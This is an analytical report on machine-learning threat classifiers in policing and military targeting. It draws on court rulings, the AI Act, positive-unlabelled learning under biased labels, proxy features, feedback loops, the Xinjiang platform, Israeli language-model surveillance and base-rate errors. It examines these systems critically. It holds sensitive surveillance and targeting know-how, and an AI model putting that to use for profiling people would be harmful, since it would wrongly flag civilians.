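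A unit might try to avoid the ban by training a model once, having an official approve it and then freezing its weights. The wording arguably allows this, since a frozen model does not change itself. But a frozen model can be as opaque as one that keeps learning, so the judges' concern about understanding its results would still apply.

Figures in the full judgment supported their concern about errors. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected at least five out of every six people whom the automated processing had flagged. That is a false discovery rate of at least 83%, measured against reviewers' decisions rather than court verdicts. The figure combines database matches with matches to the criteria, so it does not show how well behavioural profiling worked on its own. High false discovery rates are common when true cases are rare.

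Because of these errors, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the scheme's suitability depends essentially on human checks. The criteria must take account of evidence both for and against a passenger, and reviewers need objective rules for deciding whether a match is sound. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court. Under the judgment, a unit may not forward a match if its review finds nothing to support a reasonable suspicion. A match therefore justifies a review, but the suspicion must come from what the reviewer finds.

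### The German ruling on police analysis

In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws that let police in Hesse and Hamburg link and analyse their existing databases. Hesse used a platform built on software from the US company Palantir. The judges accepted that such analysis could serve a legitimate purpose, but found both laws unconstitutional. They struck down Hamburg's law and let Hesse's stay in force temporarily, with restrictions.

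The judges reasoned that combining records can reveal things about a person that no single record contains. The analysis therefore interferes with the person's control over their data even if the police collected every record lawfully. How serious the interference is depends on the amount and type of data and on the method. A simple search for links is less serious than an analysis that rates how dangerous someone is. Police may use the more serious kind only when facts point to an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. Both laws allowed far-reaching analysis without requiring such a danger.

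The judges also saw particular risks in self-learning systems, which might become hard for officials to check, but did not prohibit them outright. A state can use broader data and more powerful methods if its law sets a higher threshold for using them, or set a lower threshold if it restricts the data and methods.

### The AI Act's ban on prediction from profiling

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their behaviour, location or movements, so a score computed from behavioural data combined from several sources would generally count as profiling.

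The article does not ban systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to criminal activity. The facts must therefore come before the software is used. A detective who has a witness statement about a robbery may use software to help assess the man it names. A police force that scores every resident and then looks for evidence against the top hundred does not meet this exception, because it scores them before it has that evidence. The force might still argue that its model does not rely "solely" on profiling because some of its inputs are verifiable facts about crimes.

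In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, but these guidelines do not bind the courts. One example they give of a banned system is one that predicts terrorism from a person's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The Commission treats predictions about places as generally outside the ban, unless police turn them into assessments of individuals. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army could use a model that the Act bars police from using.

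The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Police systems that predict offending without relying solely on profiling can still count as high-risk under the Act, which brings duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Those duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, but the proposal did not change the ban, which police forces still had to follow in late 2026.

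### How a suspect differs from a combatant

A suspect may face questioning, a search or arrest, while an opposing army may kill a combatant without warning. More severe consequences do not always require stronger proof. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is a higher standard than an attacker must meet under the law of war. Neither the law of war nor the US law of stops and arrests defines its standard as a percentage that a developer could use as a threshold.

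The two categories also cover different periods. Police may pursue someone for a past crime, so they could arrest the neighbour who helped fire one rocket last year, long after he regained his protection from attack. A regular army's cook, by contrast, is a lawful target in wartime but has committed no crime by serving. If a developer labelled both police suspects and military targets as "threats", the model would learn to treat the neighbour and the cook alike.

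A defendant can challenge the evidence before a judge. Under *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), even a US citizen detained as an enemy combatant is entitled to know the factual basis for that classification and to dispute it before a neutral decision-maker. Trenga cited *Hamdi* in the watchlist case. A traveller on the watchlist can file an inquiry but will not learn whether they are listed. Someone on a military target list normally gets no notice or hearing before an attack, so the people planning the attack have to catch any mistake.

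## What do the training labels teach a threat classifier to find?

No dataset records legal status. An army has no file of everyone in a town who holds a continuous combat function, and no police database shows whom an officer could lawfully stop today. Developers therefore take labels from existing records, such as intelligence reports, arrests, detentions and watchlists. An entry in these records means that someone once suspected the person, and suspicion depends on where the agency looked as well as on what the person did.

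The lists also contain only positive cases. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results. An intelligence service that investigates two men and clears one may likewise keep a file only on the other. The model then treats the cleared man like any resident nobody has investigated.

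### The mathematics of a partial list

The standard analysis of positive unlabelled learning, the method in the Israeli presentation, comes from molecular biology. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database but were missing from it. Nobody had compiled a list of proteins that did not belong.

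Let x stand for a person's features, and assume for now that everyone on the agency's list really is a member of the armed group. A person with features x is on the list only if they are a member and the agency has found them. So:

P(known | x) = P(member | x) × e(x)

Here e(x), which statisticians call the propensity score, is the chance that the agency already knows about a member with features x. A model trained to separate people on the list from everyone else estimates the left-hand side, but the agency wants P(member | x).

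Elkan and Noto assumed that e(x) is the same number, c, for every member. If the agency knows one member in five, c is 0.2, and a person with a 50% chance of being a member scores 10%. Dividing every score by c gives the correct probability. The ranking is correct even without this step, because every score is too low by the same factor. In a simulation, they generated 500 positive and 1,000 negative examples and labelled a fifth of the positives. They estimated c at 0.193, and the corrected classifier agreed closely with one trained on all the labels wherever there was plenty of data.

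They had chosen those labels at random, which intelligence services cannot do. A service finds the members who live near its informants, use phones it can intercept, or call someone already on the list. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that most data of this kind has selection bias, for example because the labelled cases were easier to obtain or more obvious.

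### Two districts, one watched three times as closely

Suppose a town has an East and a West district, each with 1,000 residents and 100 members of an armed group. The army watches the East three times as closely, so it knows 60 of the members there and 20 in the West. Each resident's phone records show strong, some or few signs of membership, and these signs mean the same thing in both districts.

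| District and signs | Residents | Members | Known members | True chance of membership | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, strong | 100 | 50 | 30 | 50% | 30% |
| East, some | 100 | 30 | 18 | 30% | 18% |
| East, few | 800 | 20 | 12 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| West, strong | 100 | 50 | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| West, some | 100 | 30 | 6 | 30% | 6% |
| West, few | 800 | 20 | 4 | 2.5% | 0.5% |

An Eastern resident with some signs scores 18%, while a Western resident with strong signs scores 10%, although the Westerner is more likely to be a member. If the army lists the 200 people with the highest scores, all of them live in the East, and 80 are members and 120 are not. A list of the 200 people with strong signs, half from each district, would contain 100 members and 100 non-members.

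The worse list would score higher in a test against the labels. The all-Eastern list contains 48 of the 80 known members, a recall of 60%, while the better list contains 40, a recall of 50%. Among all 200 actual members, recall is 40% for the all-Eastern list and 50% for the better list.

Deleting the district from the data would solve the problem in this example, because the model would then give everyone with strong signs the same score. But the district is hard to remove from fused behavioural data. Phone masts, contacts and travel times all reveal where someone lives, and a model can learn from any of them where the army focused its attention.

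The list cannot show whether the army watches the East because more fighters live there, as an intelligence officer might argue. The army would know of 60 members in the East and 20 in the other district if both had the same number of members and it watched the East three times as closely. It would also get these numbers if it watched both districts equally and the East had three times as many members.

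### Correcting for uneven attention

If the army knew e(x), it could divide each group's score by that group's e(x), which would raise the 18% to 30% and the 10% to 50%. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*, a survey of the field (2018), concludes that a developer who understands how the labels came about can train an unbiased classifier on them, and otherwise needs extra assumptions.

Researchers have since tried to weaken those assumptions. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for selection bias improved their classifiers even when they did not know how the labels had been chosen. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) estimates membership and the propensity score together. Its method matched or beat the best existing ones on 20 datasets. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold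 calibration* criticises earlier methods for needing propensity score estimates or overly restrictive assumptions, and proposes a more general assumption.

These methods can reduce the error, but two features of intelligence data limit them. First, the dataset may not include the reasons for a label. An army may know about a fighter because his cousin is an informant, which the fighter's phone record doesn't show. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) gives a test for whether labels are a random sample. According to the paper, however, modelling becomes impossible when labelling depends on unobserved variables, unless the developer can obtain all the relevant ones.

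The equation also assumes that the list contains no non-members. Real lists contain some. An anonymous source said that Lavender's training data included civil defence workers, for example. The probability of being on the list then has a second part, which is the chance that a person is not a member multiplied by the chance that the agency lists a non-member. If the captured payroll from the earlier example names half of the town's public works drivers, and none of them fights, the first part is zero for these drivers but the second gives them a score of 50%. Dividing by e(x) does not remove the second part.

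### When the label measures something else

A well-documented case of a misleading label comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a peer-reviewed 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined software that picked patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted the cost of each patient's care. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, because Black patients had less access to care.

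The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had on average 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 versus 3.8). Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Cost had seemed a good proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. The researchers could detect the problem because the hospital also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which measured illness independently of spending. An army that labels people using its own intelligence reports may have no independent measure to check the labels against.

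Chicago police used a model for a purpose that its labels did not support. The first version of the department's Strategic Subject List, released in March 2013, predicted who would become a homicide victim. For each person, it counted how many co-arrestees, and how many co-arrestees of those co-arrestees, had later been killed. The label was unusually reliable, since police rarely misidentify homicide victims. After staff adjusted the model's ranking, the department put 426 people on the list and sent their names to district commanders with little guidance.

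*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a peer-reviewed evaluation, found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people not on it. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although only nine of them were. The department told the researchers that officers had looked through the list for suspects after shootings. The researchers acknowledge that this may have helped officers catch some of the people responsible. But the model had learned to find likely victims, and its labels contained no information about who fires guns.

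Later versions predicted who would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reported that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. Anyone whom police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a non-violent offence, received a score. The models did not score gunshot victims who had no arrest record, because the department had no identification number for victims.

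Several of the model's features counted arrests as if the person had committed the offence. The Inspector General pointed out that people who were never charged, or who were acquitted, had scores that reflected crimes no court had found them guilty of. Counting only convictions would have lowered or removed those scores. Officers also misunderstood the category. About 16% of the people with scores were confirmed gang members, but one district commander estimated that about 95% were gang members or associates. The department shut the programme down in November 2019.

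### How a score produces the next label

A list can also change the records that developers later use as labels. *Patrolling the Future*, a student thesis from 2020, found that people eligible for the Chicago list were 2.07 times as likely as similar people to be found not guilty of all charges, possibly because officers arrested them on weaker evidence. If a developer then trained a new version of the model on those arrests, it would partly be learning from the old version's output.

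Most research on this feedback concerns places. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated it in 2016 with PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will happen. PredPol uses only recorded incidents and treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, with each one temporarily raising the chance of another nearby. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes how Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population of likely drug users in Oakland from public health data and let PredPol direct the patrols. As officers' discoveries went back into the program, its predictions moved far from the true pattern of drug crime and kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods. These were predominantly Black, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019).

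Ensign and colleagues proved why this happens. In their model, an officer covers areas A and B and has an urn with red balls for A and black balls for B. Each morning she draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. When both areas have the same crime rate, the mix of colours settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls, so she never learns that the rates are equal. When a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, she eventually spends almost all her time in B, although A has 48% of the crime.

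Crime reports from residents weaken the effect because they do not depend on where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for the long-run result, and the table applies it to the same two areas.

| Weight of officers' own discoveries in the data | Share of patrols sent to A (correct share: 48%) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% |

The distortion is small when the crime rates are this close and there are plenty of independent reports. Ensign and colleagues also showed that adjusting the data before it reaches the program can stop the runaway effect and let the program learn the true rates.

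This evidence all comes from models and simulations of patrols, so it applies to scores for individuals only by analogy. A high score brings surveillance, surveillance turns up suspicious contacts, and the resulting report becomes a label. The Chicago evaluation measured the first step. People on the list were about 50% more likely than their matched counterparts to have at least one police contact card in the following year, although officers may also have recorded contacts with them more carefully. An army in hostile territory probably gets few unprompted reports from residents, which would put it near the bottom of the table.

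### Would court verdicts make better labels?

Cleaning the labels, or using only cases that a court has decided, would remove people who were wrongly labelled but would not add the fighters whom the army never noticed. If a lawyer removed the 40 administrators from the captured payroll, the model would no longer learn from their routines, but the 60 fighters left would still be only those who happened to be on the payroll.

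The British government's Homicide Prediction Project is an example of developers using verdicts as training labels. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, obtained documents on the project through freedom of information requests. Its *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* reported that Greater Manchester Police had agreed to share data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims and witnesses.

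One of those documents, the Ministry of Justice's *Target variable definition*, defines "homicide" for the project. It lists 58 offences, including wounding without intent, strangulation and arson endangering life. It leaves out causing death by dangerous driving because officials thought that the typical offenders had different characteristics and that including them would make a future model less accurate. Expected accuracy therefore helped determine which offences counted as homicide.

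The ministry published its results in December 2025 under a different name, "serious violence". *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) estimates that England and Wales have about 600 homicides a year but more than 4,600 convictions for homicide or "homicide-like" offences. Most people with the label have therefore probably not killed anyone.

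The study covered 274,811 people who already had a conviction and a completed risk assessment. Only a new conviction for serious violence counted as a positive label. Over nine years, 4.2% of the group, or roughly 11,500 people, received one. About one in five of the men the best model flagged were later convicted of serious violence. The report gives about one in 15 for women, but precision on data the model had not seen was 4.5%, or about one in 22. The ministry described the work as research, not an operational tool, though Statewatch noted that the earlier documents referred to "future operationalisation".

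The researchers also tried adding local police records, including dropped charges and incidents that led to no charge. These records covered only about 8% of the group and did not improve the ministry's predictions. The report warns that models trained on such records can reinforce bias, especially when they include people without convictions. It suggests that police forces could limit their models to people who have been convicted.

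Convictions are a stronger basis for a label than arrests, but they are still selective. A person receives the label only if they commit the offence, the police identify them and a prosecutor wins the case. In the earlier equation, e(x) becomes the chance that an offender with features x is caught and convicted. Someone whose attack the police never solved is labelled non-violent. The researchers compared false positive rates across five ethnic groups and found no clear differences after adjusting for the groups' conviction rates and other characteristics. That check also treats convictions as the truth, so it could not reveal whether police solve a larger share of one group's crimes than another's.

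An army would have far fewer verdicts to work with, because it would have to capture fighters alive and prosecute them with evidence that a court would accept. These fighters may differ a great deal from those it has not caught, who might, for example, avoid phones altogether.

A verdict also doesn't establish whether someone is a lawful target, as the case of the neighbour who helped fire a rocket last year showed. A country that makes it a crime to belong to the armed group might convict the public works driver, who has never had a combat role. And a court might acquit a member of the rocket crew for lack of evidence, but he would be a lawful target if he went back to the launcher the next day.

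## How well can behaviour stand in for the facts the law asks about?

Even with perfect labels, an army's model would still have to identify unknown fighters from their phone, travel and social data. These data mostly provide proxies for the facts that determine legal status, such as serving on a rocket crew. The value of a proxy, such as regularly calling crew members at night, depends on what share of the people who do it are fighters.

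### A uniform is also a proxy

Armies have always relied on proxies. Wolf points out that a soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and that his uniform is only evidence of this, since someone else could put it on. In a conventional war between states, the risk of error is small enough to ignore because each side can make its own soldiers wear the uniform and stop others from wearing it.

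Using a proxy is compatible with the law if it correlates strongly enough with the legally relevant facts, but few armed groups can be identified by a proxy as strong as a uniform. A uniform also has a public meaning, so civilians who want to stay safe know not to wear one, but they have no way of knowing that a second SIM card raises their threat score.

Behavioural proxies built from months of records might reveal a continuous combat function, because that role lasts. They are much less likely to show that a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, which can begin and end in one afternoon.

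### Where proxies enter the process

In Wolf's account of target verification, lawyers first decide which class of people the army may attack, such as the members of a group's armed wing. The army then chooses how to sort people, which could be with soldiers at a checkpoint, analysts with files or a model. It selects the features to sort by and applies them to each person. Finally, it has to identify and locate the people it has classed as targets.

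Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at each of these stages, because careless identification can undo careful work done earlier. During the Kosovo war, for example, attackers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building.

A soldier who meets an armed man usually only has to decide whether the man belongs to the enemy. If a model picks names from a database, someone must also establish that the person at a given address is the person on the list. The army may use a phone as a proxy for its owner. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a person on the list is a fighter and a 90% chance that he is carrying his own phone. If the two errors are unrelated and anyone else holding the phone is a civilian, a strike on the phone has an 81% chance of hitting a fighter.

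Wolf's first precaution when choosing features is to measure how many of the people flagged by them are not targets. A commander can then judge whether a better set of features is worth the delay or computing power it requires. Halving the errors spares ten civilians for every 100 people flagged if 20% of those flagged are civilians, but only one for every 200 if 1% are. Wolf considers a precaution feasible, and therefore required, when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage.

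### How weak signals combine

A set of weak proxies can be strong evidence when they occur together, and Wolf calls such a set a composite proxy feature. If 1% of a population are fighters, the odds that a random person is one are 1 to 99. If that person has a feature three times as common among fighters as among everyone else, the odds triple.

| Features present | Odds of being a fighter | Probability |
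|---|---|---|
| None considered | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| Two | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| Three | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| Four | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| Five | 243 to 99 | 71% |

This multiplication is valid only if the features are independent, meaning that having one makes a person no more likely to have another, both among fighters and among non-fighters. A reporter covering the war calls the group's spokesman, follows its channels, visits the sites of attacks, carries several SIM cards and travels at night, all because of his job. If these five features always occur together, the first triples the odds and the other four add nothing, so the evidence supports a probability of about 3%, not 71%.

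Whether features are independent greatly affects the probability that someone who shows all of them is a fighter. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 100 are fighters, and each of five features appears in 60% of fighters and 20% of everyone else. If the features are independent, about eight fighters and three other people show all five, so someone who shows them has about a 71% chance of being a fighter. If one cause, such as living near the group's headquarters, produces all five, then 60 fighters and 1,980 other people show them, and the chance is about 3%. Real features are usually partly dependent, so the true probability often lies between these figures.

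A flexible model can learn that certain features occur together if its training data contains enough civilians who have all of them. A points system cannot learn this if someone sets the weight of each feature separately. People reading a file can also mistake related features for independent evidence. In Airwars' fictional case, about 30% of Christo's Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, he has called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras have recorded him near a major base three times. An analyst could count these as three reasons for suspicion, although a brother stationed at the base would explain them all.

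### Who else leaves a fighter's traces?

People whose work or family brings them close to an armed group can have records much like a fighter's. The entries below are illustrations, not findings.

| Person | Traces shared with a fighter | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Calls to commanders, visits to attack sites | Reporting |
| Medic | Night travel, arrival soon after explosions | Treating the wounded |
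| Relative | Frequent calls, shared address or phone | Family life |
| Aid worker | Convoys through front lines, contact with the group | Negotiating and delivering aid |
| Shopkeeper | Many fighters among his contacts, bulk purchases of SIM cards | Selling phones |

Media reports about Lavender mention similar features, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that a system could mark people as targets because they attended the same school as a fighter or share an acquaintance with one. In another hypothetical case, Colijn and Podar describe a surveillance drone that is meant to follow enemy movements but starts tracking aid convoys.

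An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that a targeting system had misidentified a list of high school students as potential fighters. The only incriminating item in several people's files was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, an exam list with at least 1,000 names. This account rests on one anonymous source.

More precise sensors would not help most of the people in the table, because the records of their calls and journeys may already be entirely accurate. The error comes from what someone infers from those records.

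### Shortcuts, and why deleting a column does not remove them

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a feature that predicts the labels in its training data but has no dependable link to the category it is meant to find. Wolf gives the example of training data in which most targets belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The model may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a target. If an army then uses the model where civilians also belong to the targets' ethnic group, the model is more likely to flag those civilians.

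Suppose a region has 1,000 people, all correctly labelled as fighters or civilians. Ninety of the 100 fighters and 90 of the 900 civilians belong to group A. A model that flags everyone in group A finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 10% of the civilians. Testing it on other people from the same region would give similar results, but in a valley where everyone belongs to group A, it would flag every civilian.

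Deleting ethnicity from the data has the same problem as deleting the district in the earlier example. If the dialect in people's messages reveals their ethnic group in 95% of cases, a model that flags group A's dialect will flag 95% of group A's civilians and only 5% of group B's.

A more capable model will not necessarily avoid this shortcut. In the first region, belonging to group A predicts the label, so training on that data does little to stop the model from using it. The developer can add more civilians from group A to the data, or test the model in a region where the pattern does not hold. Sex can become a similar shortcut. Viveros Álvarez warns that biased data could lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants. This is a particular risk if every labelled fighter is male.

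### The Xinjiang police platform

Police in China's Xinjiang region use a system that treats everyday behaviour as a sign of danger, and the evidence about it is unusually detailed. The system, called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, gathers data on residents, including Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, and flags people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) analysed a copy of the app that connects officers to the platform. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered the app. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the central servers, so they could see the tasks the app gave officers but not how the central system selected people.

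The app sent officers to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity, whose phones dropped off the network, or who had stayed abroad "too long". It listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and software that hides a user's location. The app also covered people who avoided their neighbours or rarely used the front door, and the relatives of someone with a new phone number. Officers could choose from 36 types of people who required special attention.

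It is hard to say which legally decisive facts these proxies were supposed to indicate. Human Rights Watch notes that Chinese law did not criminalise using WhatsApp or limit how long a person could stay abroad.

Much of the system appeared to use simple "if a, then b" rules. For example, if the person buying petrol for a car was not its registered owner, the platform prompted an officer to find out why. Human Rights Watch could not establish how far the central system also used algorithms that learn from data. Xinjiang is therefore stronger evidence about the use of weak proxies than about machine learning. A hand-written rule needs the same proof of correlation as a learned weight, although outsiders can read a rule more easily once they have the code.

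A leaked spreadsheet later showed that people whom the platform flagged could be detained. Human Rights Watch's *China big data program targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analysed this list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Uyghurs abroad helped to verify it by identifying 18 of the people named as close relatives. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but did not accuse any of these people of committing, supporting or plotting violence. About four in five of these people were listed because of something a relative had done. Another entry concerned a woman who had received four calls from a foreign number, and when Human Rights Watch rang it, her sister answered.

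Most of the app's criteria did not mention ethnicity or religion, but Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the Aksu list was Uyghur. Uyghurs made up 80% of residents in the area, so a random selection of 2,000 residents would have included about 400 people from other groups. Criteria that correlated with ethnicity or religion may explain part of this difference, but some criteria explicitly concerned religion, and officials decided whom to detain after the platform flagged people.

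Kang's (2025) AP investigation, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, found more explicit discrimination. Software from the Chinese firm Landasoft attached tags such as "studied abroad" to people, and administrators questioned and scored them before deciding whom to detain. Administrators often used a 100-point score that deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur. According to leaked emails, Landasoft had based the software on i2, a police analysis program owned by IBM. The investigation also drew on a leaked copy of the software and interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers.

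Leaked documents show that the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of 2017, and the authorities detained most of them. Kang found emails in which engineers rushed to fix a software bug so that hundreds of people in the high-risk category could go free. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, said that officers were told that "computers cannot lie". The Xinjiang government told AP that it uses surveillance to fight terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group.

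### What language models change

A phone record shows who called whom, but a language model can process what they said, which can bring an analyst closer to the facts that the legal definitions depend on. If a man says he will bring the rockets tonight, his words are evidence of a specific hostile act, while the time of his call is not.

Israel's army has used language software on intercepted conversations, according to anonymous sources and company data. In *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported that an Israeli intelligence officer used Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to search transcribed and translated calls and messages. Azure could find people giving each other directions, for example, and the army could compare the results with its own targeting systems.

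Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit, was also building its own large language model. Three security sources confirmed the project for +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian published in March 2025. One source said the training data contained 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, had already described the project in a public lecture, where he explained that existing models could handle formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. The unit was still training its model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had begun to use it.

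Two sources told +972 Magazine that smaller models had already helped the army find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another said that one model searched for words that indicated "troublemaking", and that the army had used such models to predict who might throw stones. Anger is a weak proxy for violence, particularly in an occupied population where many people may have reason to be angry. A stated wish to attack someone is stronger evidence, but it is not itself an attack.

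A large model could also answer direct questions about a person. Ori Goshen, joint head of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, said such a tool could tell an officer whether someone had ever committed a particular act. A lawyer would ask nearly the same question. A plain "yes" would look like a fact that settles the legal question, even if the model had inferred it from call patterns or made it up. Goshen, some of whose employees worked on the project as reservists, warned that the answers often make no sense. An officer therefore needs the original recording as well as the answer.

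Checking the recording takes time. Mednick and colleagues reported that a person's profile listed the times of calls and the people on them, but that officers had to take an extra step to hear the audio or see a translated transcript. The military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but one intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes caused by wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its speech recognition model, can invent text, including violent rhetoric. The data that AP reviewed did not show which OpenAI models the army used.

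Language software can also repeat one error across several pieces of evidence. If a transcription program transcribes a harmless word as "rocket", the mistake then appears in the translation, the summary and the results of a keyword search, and it may also raise the person's score. An analyst who finds the same claim in four places could take the repetition as confirmation, although all four come from one badly transcribed call.

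Sources quoted in +972 Magazine were less worried about accuracy in the West Bank than about the number of arrests. Commanders who do not know Arabic can read translated intelligence directly and choose suspects from growing lists. Several sources said that the army could often hold someone without trial on a vague suspicion, under orders it can extend every six months. Because the army needs so little evidence, it has little reason to look for an innocent explanation. The army's spokesperson did not answer the reporters' specific questions, but said that professionals oversee a rigorous process to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

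In September 2025 Microsoft cut off the Israeli military's access to technology used to run a system that collected millions of Palestinian phone calls a day, according to the Guardian report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (2025). Losing that access may not stop Unit 8200 from using its own model, since Goshen said security agencies need to run such tools on internal systems.

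### Can richer data show that someone is innocent?

More data can protect people whose behaviour looks suspicious. In Wolf's example, a system estimates a 90% probability that a person belongs to the target class. When it also considers that the person is a woman, the estimate falls to 0.1%, because women are so rare in that class.

The reporter could benefit in the same way. Suppose a simple system treats his five traces as independent and gives him a 71% probability of being a fighter. An analyst then finds that he regularly publishes news reports under his own name, which is 50 times as common among non-fighters who show these traces as among fighters who do. This one fact outweighs the five misleading traces, reducing his odds of being a fighter from 243:99 to about 5:99, a probability of about 5%.

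The duty to verify gives armies a reason to look for such facts. An attack on the public works driver would be hard to defend if his job description was already in the army's database. Wolf also sees no inherent reason why a system that uses AI must wrongly flag more people than humans would. The Israeli military told Mednick and colleagues that its AI tools had made intelligence more accurate and often helped to minimise civilian casualties, but the passages they quoted from its statement contained no figures.

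Extra data helps only if someone uses it to test the suspicion. The Xinjiang app let officers record innocent explanations, such as renovation, new appliances or farming for high electricity use. But an official told Human Rights Watch that he and his colleagues had too many cases to check properly. In the early days, village committees and police detained anyone officers marked as suspicious. Later, officers often asked leading questions to clear people quickly. In either period, a recorded explanation did not mean that anyone had checked whether it was true.

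A larger file also contains more coincidences. Suppose investigators check 100 unrelated traits, each found in 5% of innocent people. An innocent person will have five of them on average, and only about 0.6% of innocent people will have none. An investigator who collects only the matches can therefore build a file on almost anyone. A sound method would also count the 95 or so traits that the person does not have.

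People also differ in how much evidence of innocence they leave. A well-known reporter has years of published work, while the local driver who takes him to the front may have only a phone and a record of the same journeys, so collecting more data could clear the reporter but leave the driver on the list.

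## How many of the people flagged are wrongly flagged when true cases are rare?

The share of wrong names on a list depends on both the model's quality and the number of true cases. In the invented town of 1,000 people, analysts had labelled 100 as militants, and 36% of the people the model flagged did not have that label. If the town had only one militant, the same model would still flag about 50 other residents, so at least 98% of its list would be wrong.

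### Bayes' rule for flags

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. A population of N people contains b × N members, and the model flags r × b × N of them. It also flags f × (1 − b) × N of the non-members. Precision is the members' share of everyone flagged, and N cancels out:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which turns the chance that a member gets flagged into the chance that a flagged person is a member. For the town, that chance is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%, so the false discovery rate is 36%.

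The table shows the precision of two models as members become rarer. Both find 80% of members, but the second flags far fewer non-members.

| Base rate | Precision if f is 5% | Precision if f is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 7.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.016% | 0.8% |

A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a member by r / f, just as a suspicious feature multiplied them in the earlier example. For the town's model, r / f is 16. When members are rare, most flags are correct only if f is smaller than about r × b.

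In *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Schneier quotes a hypothetical example in which 1,000 terrorists live among 300 million Americans and mass surveillance finds 40% of the terrorists. The system would correctly flag 400 people, so for at least half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than 400 others, or about one innocent person in 750,000.

### Searching 55 million phones for couriers

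The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried a search of this kind in Pakistan with a program called SKYNET. Slides from June 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published, describe the experiment. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out that outsiders do not know whether the agency later refined the method or dropped it.

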